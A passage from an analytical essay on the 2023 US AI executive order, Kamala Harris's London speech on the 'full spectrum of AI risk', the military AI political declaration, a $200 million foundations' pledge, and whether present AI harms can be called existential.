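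The provisions on public benefits are more concrete. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use to run its programmes. The plan was meant to promote telling recipients that such a system exists, checking regularly for unjust denials, and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. The Department of Agriculture had to give similar guidance for its own programmes, including how to audit the logic behind individual decisions.

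Section 8 concerns patients, passengers, students and consumers. One provision created an "AI safety program" for health care, using "safety" in its ordinary medical sense. The program would develop a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI and set specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients, including through bias.

On privacy, Biden directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, to find out what personal information agencies were buying from data brokers. He also told NIST to explain how to evaluate differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual member. The order could not create a general privacy law, which only Congress can pass.

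Section 10 has the most practical force of the five. It directed OMB to require minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. The suggested practices, drawn from the Blueprint and the NIST Framework, were to consult the public, check data quality, look for and reduce discrimination, give notice when AI is used, keep monitoring the system, and offer human consideration and a remedy to people it has harmed. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer to take responsibility. Much of the Blueprint, which a year earlier had been optional advice, would become a condition of using AI in government. The exception was national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

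### Who had to do what, and under what authority

The provisions differ greatly in legal force.

| Subject | Who must act | Authority | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models and clusters (4.2(a)) | Developers and cluster owners, once Commerce requires it | Defense Production Act | Report |
| Foreign cloud customers (4.2(c)–(d)) | US cloud companies, once Commerce makes the rules | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Report customers, cut off resellers that do not report |
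| Made-to-order DNA (4.4(b)) | Researchers with federal grants | Conditions on funding | Buy from suppliers that screen orders |
| Police, courts and prisons (7.1(b)) | Attorney general | President's control of his departments | Study and advise |
| Hiring and housing (7.3) | Labor and housing departments | Existing anti-discrimination law | Publish guidance |
| Finance and consumer protection (7.3, 8(a)) | Independent regulators | None over these agencies | Consider using their powers |
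| Government use of AI (10.1(b)) | Federal agencies | President's control of the executive branch | Follow minimum practices |

Only the order's security provisions could lead to new duties for AI companies. No provision gave anyone the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model in the United States. The order shows that the government took dangerous models seriously enough to demand information about them. By the standard set out at the beginning, a duty to report test results is modest evidence of acceptance.

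The provisions on present harms look weaker as written. Independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, are only "encouraged" to act, because the order's definition of an agency excludes them. By its terms, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a person who lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm could not sue under it.

Still, comparing only the order's new duties understates the protection against present harms. Employers already had to obey laws on discrimination and wages, as landlords did the Fair Housing Act, and guidance could help agencies apply these laws to software. No comparable law forbade a company to release a model that could help design a pathogen, so Biden had to stretch a defence statute just to learn about such models. The provisions on present harms were also more demanding in one respect, because federal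 agencies would have to change how they treated people, while AI developers would mainly have to send in reports.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in the order and found that more than 50 federal bodies had the main responsibility for them. All the requirements fall on federal entities. For example, HAI's line-by-line tracker lists the reporting duty as a task for the secretary of commerce, who must impose it on companies.

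Sections 4, 5 and 10, on safety, innovation and government use, contain about two thirds of the order's requirements. The largest single subject is the recruitment of AI experts to the government, with 21 requirements. Safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction together account for 23. Stanford HAI warned that raw counts are a poor measure of importance, since some tasks are much larger than others. It was also slightly inconsistent about which section has the longest list, naming Section 4 in its article but Sections 5 and 10 in a chart caption.

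The order set deadlines for 90 per cent of the requirements in Section 4, compared with 64 per cent in the civil rights section and 50 per cent in the sections on workers and privacy. Earlier Stanford research had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks that had deadlines. The White House was evidently in more of a hurry over security, although some civil rights work, such as enforcing existing law, has no natural end date. Almost all the deadlines fell within a year, perhaps because the drafters knew that another president could revoke the order, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

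### What the order's language shows

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as risk management, with the nation as the thing to be protected. They based this reading partly on how often certain themes appeared in their 25 texts. They labelled passages with one or more of 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. For each document, they then calculated each code's share of all the codes applied.

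A two-author study compared the order with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In the order, "risk" accounts for 42.24 per cent of codings, "regulation" for 20.32 per cent and "militarization" for only 1.60 per cent. In the commission's report, "militarization" accounts for 10.67 per cent and "regulation" for 3.34 per cent. The study concludes that the commission spoke of threats, with an enemy and a need for exceptional action, while the White House spoke of risks that officials could manage through precautions and rules.

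The figures support the claim that the two documents differ in emphasis, but they are weaker evidence about why. The commission's mandate was national security, as the authors acknowledge, so it would naturally write more about armed forces and rivals. Biden had also put military and intelligence uses into the separate memorandum, which removed much of the material that would have counted as "militarization". The low share for that category in the order therefore does not mean that the administration thought little about military AI.

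Coding of this kind also cannot measure legal force. "Regulation" can cover both a sentence that encourages a regulator to consider an issue and one that compels a company to report. A high share for "risk" also doesn't show whether the risk is to a tenant or to the whole population. The study reports no check of whether two people would code the same passage the same way, so the decimal places suggest more precision than the method can provide.

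The authors argue more convincingly that the reporting duty fits within normal politics, because governments routinely demand similar information from drug and aircraft manufacturers. This is true of the duty's content, but the legal powers behind it were less ordinary. Biden used a defence production law for developers and emergency powers for cloud companies. Still, he used these powers to collect information, which is far from the exceptional measures that securitization theory describes.

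### Who shaped the order

Harris's documented contribution concerns the order's timing. On the day of her London speech, Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt reported in Politico that, according to a White House official, she had asked colleagues in June 2023 for a timeline for finishing the order as fast as possible. Several officials said she wanted a completed order to present on her trip. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that supported her AI policy, reposted the article in July 2024 as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off*. The officials were anonymous members of her own administration, describing her on a day when they wanted her to look influential, but the date of the signing fits their account.

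Her influence on the order's content is harder to establish. Fortune (2025) described her as a champion of efforts to curb discriminatory AI tools in government, which would connect her with Sections 7 and 10. This description is consistent with her meetings and statements earlier in 2023, but it does not identify any passage that she wrote or changed.

The argument over Section 4 centres on the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked for the American government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been a technology adviser in Biden's White House until June 2022. The Republican senator Ted Cruz alleged in a letter to Matheny, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that RAND had played "an outsized role" in drafting the order. Cruz relied on a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4. He added that the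 order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023.

A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise when the government asked. The two accounts agree that RAND helped but differ over how much. The match with the six recommendations suggests that RAND influenced the order, but its researchers may have already known what the White House was planning. The list of dangerous abilities in the reporting duty also closely resembles the July commitments, so it could have come from those rather than from a RAND draft.

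Cruz saw a conflict of interest in RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, gave RAND $10.5 million in the month the order was signed, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists an earlier gift of $5.5 million. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts, and he put them into training, a graduate school, research on China and a fund for policy research. Neither record mentions the order.

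Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). But Moskovitz had been a major early investor in Anthropic.

According to the same article, Matheny brought Ben Buchanan into the White House to work on AI policy. Buchanan came from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. He told the Washington Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and ethics requirements, and that he took direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He also noted that Trump had used the same hiring law.

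People who feared an AI catastrophe probably influenced Section 4, but that does not mean Biden adopted their reasons. In the order, he justified asking developers about self-replication by the needs of national defence, a reason that would make sense even to an official who thought human extinction from AI was fantasy.

### Too weak on the police, too intrusive for developers

Critics on the left thought the order did too little about the government's own harmful uses of AI. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* quoted Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner welcomed the order as an important first step with real accountability for federal agencies, but regretted that it "stops short of prohibiting" very harmful uses in areas such as federal law enforcement.

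The text largely supports him. It asks for a report and recommendations on policing. Its instruction to prevent discrimination in federal programmes explicitly excludes agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers. The order does not ban face-matching software, even if a faulty match leads police to arrest the wrong person. The minimum practices in Section 10 could still apply to federal police, since they cover any government use that affects rights, but the order left their details and any exceptions to OMB. Biden also had little direct authority over state and local police, who make most arrests.

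Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, feared instead that these same practices would stop agencies from using AI at all. In a passage quoted by The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, he called the restrictions a "potential catastrophe" for the spread of AI in the public sector, because the administration had ignored agencies' budgets and administrative limits. His concern about capacity is reasonable, because Biden gave agencies a great deal of work but could not give them new money. But the order was hardly meant to slow federal use, since it also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright and called for hiring many more experts.

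Mittelsteadt's colleague Brent Skorup objected to the demands on developers, telling Nover that many "modest-sized and open-source companies" would face scrutiny they had never expected. At the initial thresholds, this was unlikely for makers of general-purpose models, who would have needed several times the computing power behind GPT-4 to be covered. It was more plausible for makers of biological models, and for any company that Commerce might later bring in by lowering a threshold. But like Conner, Skorup was pleased that Biden had told agencies to protect people's rights when the government used AI.

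Cruz went furthest, writing that Section 4 let officials monitor every company considering an AI model and that the administration would use "woke" safety standards to control what Americans could see and share. His first claim leaves out the thresholds, and his second has little support in the text, which calls for test results from companies but gives officials no power to remove or forbid anything a model produces.

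Cruz's argument had some basis in the order's text. The order never defines "safe", and its definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs. Harris had also publicly given AI risk a very wide meaning, and Cruz quoted her words as evidence of how far officials might stretch NIST's safety standards. Civil rights groups wanted safety to include discrimination so that the government would take discrimination more seriously, while Cruz treated that broad meaning as a reason to distrust the testing of dangerous models.

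## What Harris said in London on 1 November 2023

Two days after Biden signed the order, Harris presented American AI policy to a foreign audience at the US Embassy in London. About 250 guests from companies, universities, civil society and other countries attended, including the former British prime minister Theresa May. Bilbassy-Charters, who took notes for the rest of the press, recorded that Harris walked to the podium at 1.44 pm and finished at 1.59 pm. A screen behind her showed the title "Artificial Intelligence: In Service of Public Interest".

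The British government set the agenda at Bletchley Park, but Harris could choose her own topics at the embassy. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that she would join Sunak's summit the next day but would first "speak more broadly" about the principles behind American policy. She said leaders in government, civil society and business had a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from AI's potential harms and let everyone enjoy its benefits. She mentioned new medicines, better harvests and progress against climate change, then turned to the harms.

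### Cyberattacks and bioweapons

Harris began with the dangers of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-formulated bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". People often call these the existential threats of AI, she said, because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She called the threats profound "without question" and said they "demand global action".

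Harris said humanity was threatened, which is stronger evidence of acceptance than anything Biden or the White House spokespeople had said in public about the extinction warning. Biden had attributed the worry to scientists, and his order never describes a threat to humanity as a whole. Unlike Sunak six days earlier, Harris did not add that the danger was unlikely.

The same passage is also evidence of dilution. Harris went from millions of lives to the existence of humanity in a single sentence, without explaining how either danger could grow so large. She also attributed the word "existential" to other people. A listener could easily have concluded that it was just the usual label for very large attacks.

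Both of Harris's examples were of misuse. She did not mention loss of control, the other half of the summit's agenda. She said that developers would have to give the government the results of their safety tests, but did not say that these could include results from tests for self-replication.

The order covered the evasion of human control, so Harris's omission of the subject did not reflect American policy as a whole. She did not simply forget it at the podium, since the official who briefed reporters before the speech gave the same two examples. Her office may have found misuse easier to explain in fifteen minutes or considered loss of control too speculative. She asked for action only against dangers that people can take seriously without believing AI might escape human control.

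### Four questions about present harms

Harris then said that "additional threats" also demanded action. These were already causing harm, and "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples and asked of each whether it was not existential:

- for an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm
- for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs
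- for the family of a young father who goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition
- for democracy, when people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-enabled disinformation

Harris named no actual victims and gave no figures for how often such things happen. Who or what is threatened changes with each question, from a man to a woman, a family and a system of government.

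Her wording also became bolder during the speech. She introduced the harms as ones that "feel" existential, which defenders of the extinction frame could accept without changing their position. In her questions, she then asked whether the harms *are* existential. Whether or not that wider usage is justified, it is evidence that the word "existential" was being both diluted and contested.

But Harris limited her disagreement. She called the present harms "additional" and said they "also" demanded action. She did not claim that they should come first or that extinction was a fantasy. She began the passage with the threats to humanity but spent more time on the harms to individuals and democracy.

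### The definition of AI safety

Harris concluded from these examples that the definition of AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", which she described as threats to humanity as a whole, as well as to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations.

Harris's office sent reporters extracts from the prepared text about half an hour before she spoke. The speech she delivered differs from the extracts in several small ways.

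| Prepared text | Speech as delivered |
|---|---|
| "because they could endanger the very existence of humanity" | "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence of humanity" |
| "to define AI safety we must consider and address" | "to define AI safety, I offer that we must consider and address" |
| "To make sure AI is safe" | "to make sure that AI is truly safe" |

With the words "I offer that", Harris turned an instruction into a proposal. The phrasing suited a guest about to attend her host's summit, and with it she also acknowledged that other people defined safety differently. The word "truly" strengthens the sentence by implying that protection against catastrophes alone would leave AI unsafe. Speakers often add such phrases without much thought, so these changes are weak evidence of a change of mind between the draft and the speech.

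Harris's definition is evidence that the meaning of "safety" was contested, but only mildly. Someone who wanted to reserve the word for catastrophes would have to reject her definition, but the British government would not, since its own definition was also broad. The signatories of the Statement on AI Risk could also have accepted hers if the danger to humanity kept its priority within the spectrum, but Harris did not say whether it would.

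### The White House explains the speech to reporters

The background note her office sent out before the speech is more direct about whom she was arguing with. The unnamed official wrote that "many voices" wanted governments and companies to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The official said the United States agreed that these were profound risks that required global action, but that Harris was using her time in Britain "to make the case that there are other harms that we also must address". She believed that governments "can and must" deal with both.

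This is the clearest disagreement in the material accompanying the speech, because the official described a rival view about priorities and rejected it. The note does not name anyone who held that view. The organisers of the Statement did not hold it, as Hendrycks had made clear in May. The description fits the summit's agenda better, although British officials had left other harms to other forums rather than dismissing them. The White House chose to argue against an overriding focus on the danger to humanity, which was easier to reject than the signatories' position. It also avoided the harder question of how much attention and money that danger should get when resources are limited.

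The note lists "bias and discrimination and mis- and dis-information" as the harms Harris wanted to highlight. The official argued that technological change had often left behind workers, women, communities of color and people outside the richest countries, and that rules should come before problems "fester". Sunak had made a similar argument for acting early, but about catastrophes.

After the speech, Harris's office circulated a White House summary, the *ICYMI* ("in case you missed it"). It changed the "full spectrum of AI risk" to the "full spectrum of current and looming risks". It emphasised that Harris had "specifically called out" ways in which AI was already causing harm, and did not mention cyberattacks, bioweapons or any threat to humanity. These omissions are evidence that the summary diluted her message, since anyone who read it without the speech would not have learned that Harris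 had spoken about the survival of humanity.

### Companies, Congress and the "false choice"

After defining safety, Harris talked about her mother, a scientist who had wanted to end breast cancer, as an example of what innovation can do for people. She then reviewed the administration's record, beginning with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She gave three examples of what the new order would do, two of which deal mainly with present harms: set up a reporting program for unsafe AI in hospitals, help consumers recognise AI-made images and sound, and require developers to submit safety test results.

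Harris's second example was not quite accurate. She said that technology companies "will create new tools" to identify AI-made content, as if the order required them to. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), the companies had promised such tools voluntarily, while the order committed the government to develop guidelines.

Harris offered to keep working with the companies but was also tough on them. She said commercial interests were deciding how to build, train, test and secure large language models, and that those decisions could affect all of society. She called the July commitments an "initial step" and a "minimum" baseline, repeating the word "minimum". She said history had shown that, without regulation and strong oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. The background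 note goes a little further, setting the people's interest against those of "tech companies or authoritarian governments".

This account of the cause applies to both ends of her spectrum, since a company in a hurry might release a biased hiring program or a model that helps someone make a weapon. The account does not depend on any belief about superintelligence, and it led Harris to the usual remedies for corporate misconduct: legislation, enforcement and public pressure. She wanted Congress to pass laws on AI and privacy, and pointed out that existing laws on privacy, transparency, accountability and consumer protection applied to AI companies.

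Harris also moved the words "we must do so swiftly" when she delivered the speech. In the prepared extract, they followed a sentence about protecting the public and advancing innovation together. At the podium, she attached them to a sentence about Congress and the president passing laws. This made her sound more eager for legislation than she had in the extract, and much more eager than Sunak, who had promised not to "rush to regulate". But she did not endorse a bill, propose licences for large models or ask for a power to stop their release.

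Near the end of the speech, Harris repeated an argument from her July meeting with civil rights and consumer groups, saying that she and Biden rejected the "false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation". This is convincing for many present harms, since a hospital gains from software that makes fewer mistakes and a company can correct a biased program without abandoning it. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous systems. If developers cannot prove that a very powerful model is safe, a government may have to choose between delaying it and accepting the risk. A few weeks earlier, the policy paper *Taking control* had asked the summit to agree on such limits. Harris's argument excluded that choice, although she implied that some rules could do damage when she asked for laws that would not stifle innovation. Her "false choice" argument is therefore evidence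 that she did not fully accept the extinction frame, since strong action to prevent extinction could require a government to give up some innovation.

The initiatives she brought to London also focused more on present harms. The White House announced a new AI Safety Institute, draft rules for the government's own use of AI, a hackathon against AI-generated robocalls, an effort to agree international standards for labelling AI content, and a pledge on responsible government use that it hoped to develop with a coalition of 38 countries. She had said that cyberattacks and bioweapons demanded global action, but the institute's planned cooperation with its British counterpart was the only international initiative on the list clearly connected to them.

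### The declaration on military AI

Harris announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment to the responsible military use of AI. The United States had first published it on 16 February 2023 at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague. The first draft mostly restated American policy, and no other country publicly signed it, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024). American diplomats then negotiated a new text with other governments.

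The number of countries is slightly uncertain. The White House listed 30, about four fifths of them European, plus the United States. Depp also counted 31 original signatories. Steene and Jenks, both Pentagon advisers, gave 32 for the same day in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Steene had helped to develop the declaration.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures that states "should" carry out. Armed forces should use AI in line with international law, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence systems, and reduce unintended bias. They should train staff to understand each system's limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice without thinking. Systems should have well-defined uses, documentation that defence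 staff can audit, and rigorous testing for as long as they are in use. The final measure is to have safeguards, such as the ability to switch off systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior".

Harris made the declaration sound firmer than it is. She said it included "a rigorous legal review process" and a commitment that AI systems would always operate within international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Under the text, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", and Steene and Jenks explain that reviews are only one example. They also stress that the declaration is not legally binding and adds no obligations under international law.

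The measure on switching systems off comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything Harris said in the speech. But it is mainly about malfunction, and does not include preparing for a system that resists being switched off. It applies to every military use of AI, and Steene and Jenks illustrate it with automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which can react faster than a human controller.

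The most important change from the February draft was the removal of a passage asking states to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise the weapons. Their reluctance had nothing to do with doubts about AI, but the passage was the one that dealt most directly with a possible catastrophe for humanity. Britain, France and the United States had promised in a separate statement to keep such control, and Depp wanted all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, to do the same.

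At first the declaration gained support quickly. By 13 November it had 45 endorsing countries, though China was not among them, Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. In March 2024 more than 150 representatives of 60 countries met near Washington to discuss how to carry it out. They formed three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024): the United States and Bahrain would lead on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal on training and accountability, and Austria on legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. "This is not just a piece of paper," said Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official. By late October close to 60 countries supported the declaration, according to Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks (DefenseScoop, 2024).

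The full group had planned to meet again in 2025, but the process stopped when the Trump administration took office, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI. The US *Explanation of vote* said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control" over the technology and American forces. It also welcomed engagement outside the UN with other countries, which could have been a reason to revive the declaration's meetings.

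American participation declined outside the UN too. In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, adopted an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, limited constraints on AI to "any lawful use". Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the countries at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, agreed to a declaration on military AI the next month, but the United States and China did not. In June the United States stayed away from informal UN talks in Geneva. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) concluded in July that Washington had suspended its efforts on the declaration despite considerable support from like-minded states. Because the declaration was voluntary, the administration could abandon this work without breaking any treaty.

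The Trump administration returned to one idea behind the deleted nuclear clause. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China had never joined the American declaration, and in 2024 it had refused to support the REAIM summit's text, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is correct, Xi gave Trump a general assurance on a subject that the Biden administration had tried to settle in detail with dozens of other countries.

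### The foundations' $200 million

Harris also announced that ten American foundations had committed an initial $200 million in response to her call. They were the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

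The ten funders organised the effort around five aims: protecting democracy and rights, encouraging innovation in the public interest, helping workers through changes caused by AI, making AI more transparent and accountable, and supporting international rules. None of these aims explicitly covers catastrophic risk, though the last two could include it. Michele Lawrence Jawando, senior vice president of the Omidyar Network, came closer to Harris's "full spectrum" when she wrote in the network's announcement of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had supported RAND and other work on catastrophic risks, was not one of the ten.

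In the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the foundations promised to align their grants with Harris's priorities, coordinate new work, and meet in the new year with people from other sectors to review progress. They did not create a joint fund. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) described the initiative's purpose as supporting projects on equity, democracy and human rights worldwide.

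The pledge's effect is hard to establish because the White House did not say how much each foundation would give, over what period, or how much of the money was for grants already planned. Harris said the foundations had "already made" the commitment, which leaves open whether her call produced new money or brought existing programmes together under one name. The pledge did not depend on Biden's order or on an appropriation from Congress, so a later president could not cancel it as Trump cancelled the order.

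## Can harms to a person or a democracy be called existential?

Harris made her case for a broad definition of AI safety mainly through questions and left part of the reasoning to her listeners. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A threat is existential if it endangers the existence of something that matters.
2. Some present harms do this to the people and institutions they affect.
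3. AI safety must cover existential threats from AI.
4. So AI safety must cover those present harms.

Harris did not state the third premise and hardly needed to, since the summit's hosts had invited governments to discuss very large dangers. The conclusion follows if "existential" means the same thing in all four lines.

### What philosophers mean by existential risk

The technical term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A danger is endurable if its victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it destroys them or cripples them so badly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom called a risk existential only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or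 permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

This is a very strict test. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not meet it, because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom still called such events "extremely horrible."

Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bales explains in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that this covers extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe but not the only one.

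Public debate has used the term much more loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides used "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" almost interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction. Specialists also have difficulty defining the term. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, wrote that it was "not completely clear" what the notion amounted to, and compared definitions based on lost potential with others based on lost expected value. But these disagreements are about how much humanity would have to lose, and the ruin of one person would clearly fall short under any of the definitions.

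Bostrom's scheme does have a place for Harris's examples, though under other names.

| Harris's example | Scope | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| An older man loses his healthcare plan | Personal | Terminal if he dies or suffers permanent damage for lack of care |
| An abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfakes | Personal | Usually endurable, though the abuse may escalate |
| A young father goes to prison wrongly | Personal | Endurable if the authorities release him soon; Bostrom counts a life sentence as terminal |
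| Disinformation undermines democracy | Local, or global if it happens in many countries | Terminal for a democracy that never recovers |

Only the last example could become existential in Bostrom's or Ord's sense, and only if it ended in something like a permanent worldwide tyranny. Harris took a word that Bostrom had used for global, terminal risks and applied it to much smaller ones, including some that the victims could recover from.

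### Where the word changes its meaning

If "existential" refers to humanity throughout Harris's argument, the second premise is false, because a wrongful arrest doesn't endanger humanity. If it refers to whatever matters to the person affected, the second premise is true of some of her examples, but the third becomes a much bigger claim than her audience had accepted. A fatal car crash or the closure of a family bakery would then be an existential threat. The argument is persuasive only if the listener takes the word narrowly in the third premise and broadly in the others, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

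The change of meaning matters because the reasons people have for giving existential risks priority don't apply to Harris's examples. Bostrom argued that humanity had learned to manage other dangers by trial and error, which is impossible if humanity cannot recover from the first error. He also counted the loss to all later generations. But police who arrest the wrong man can release him, compensate him and change their procedures. A patient who dies after losing his care cannot be helped, but his insurer can still correct the software before it harms someone else.

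Other speakers also stretched the word. Asked about superintelligent AI as a risk to the species, the researcher Joy Buolamwini told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that the "x-risk" she worried about was "being excoded", her term for being harmed by AI systems. She mentioned autonomous weapons and people who die slowly because AI denies them health care, housing or work. She redefined the term openly, so her use misleads nobody, and deaths fit the idea of a terminal harm better than deepfakes do. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* used the word for the gradual loss of human abilities such as judgment. Humanity would survive that loss, as the essay says.

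Harris could reply that she was asking for moral attention, and that it is callous to tell a prisoner's family that their disaster belongs in the wrong category. There is something to this. A label also cannot settle how much a danger matters, which depends partly on probability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the usual argument for working on unlikely extinction scenarios: the loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it saves

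8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

on average. A reform of medical software that was certain to save 10,000 lives would do more good by this measure, although the harm it prevented would not be existential in Bostrom's sense. Anyone who also counts future generations will reach a very different answer. Either way, the comparison depends on numbers and on a view about future people, and Harris offered neither.

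### Security for persons

A better defence of Harris begins with the question of who is owed security. In its *Human Development Report* of 1994, the United Nations Development Programme argued that governments had defined security too narrowly, as protecting territory and national interests, while most people worried more about hunger, disease, unemployment, crime and repression. It proposed "human security", which concerns the protection of individuals, and divided it into economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security.

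Harris's examples fit this list well. Losing a healthcare plan threatens health security, and the programme named violence by a partner as a threat to personal security. Wrongful imprisonment and the corruption of public debate both concern political security. On this view, "existential to whom?" is a useful question because governments must say whose security they are protecting to answer it.

The political scientist Roland Paris objected in 2001 that the concept of human security was so broad that it gave policymakers little help in choosing between competing goals. The "full spectrum of AI risk" shares this well-known weakness, because Harris said that governments must manage all the dangers but gave no way of ranking them.

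The United Nations programme argued that governments owed people protection from many kinds of serious harm, and it also did not need to claim that unemployment was existential. Harris could have argued similarly that governments should protect people from serious harm by AI, that AI already seriously harms individuals and institutions, and that a definition of AI safety should cover the harms that governments should protect people from. Her conclusion follows from these premises without her having to redefine "existential".

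Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach much the same conclusion about AI safety as a research field in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They propose that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. One of their reasons is that the same techniques often apply to small and large harms. A language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both result from its training data, so researchers who separate the two may miss the common cause.

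They also argue, on practical grounds, that if the field covers only catastrophes, funders will automatically pass over work on bias or privacy, and governments will leave experts on these subjects out of discussions of safety. Harris's office had the same worry when it asked who had been included. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders and officials to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent.

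They anticipate the objection that this would make the world less safe by taking priority away from catastrophic risks. They answer that such risks would lose only their automatic priority, and would still come first if work on them prevented more harm, which they doubt. The reply is fair in principle, but it works only if funders can compare the projects. A researcher can count how many people a hiring program has wrongly rejected, but nobody can count extinctions that did not happen. Funders who rely on measurable results may therefore neglect catastrophic risks even when work on them would prevent more harm.

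A broad definition also does not require every meeting to cover every harm it includes. Climate negotiators can agree that litter harms the environment without discussing it. Sunak's government already defined AI safety broadly and still chose to spend two days mostly on misuse and loss of control. The repaired argument supports Harris's definition, but it does not establish whether governments should prioritize extinction over the other harms the definition includes.

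### The cases behind the four examples

Harris's examples have close parallels in documented cases.

**Care denials.** Two weeks after the speech, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing-home care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90 per cent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The company denied that the tool made coverage decisions. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is not the algorithm's overall error rate. These patients lost payment for particular care rather than their whole plan, so a closer match to Harris's example is Tennessee, where a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state's automated eligibility system had unlawfully deprived people of Medicaid, public health insurance for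 people on low incomes. That system followed programmed rules, so it is debatable whether it counts as AI.

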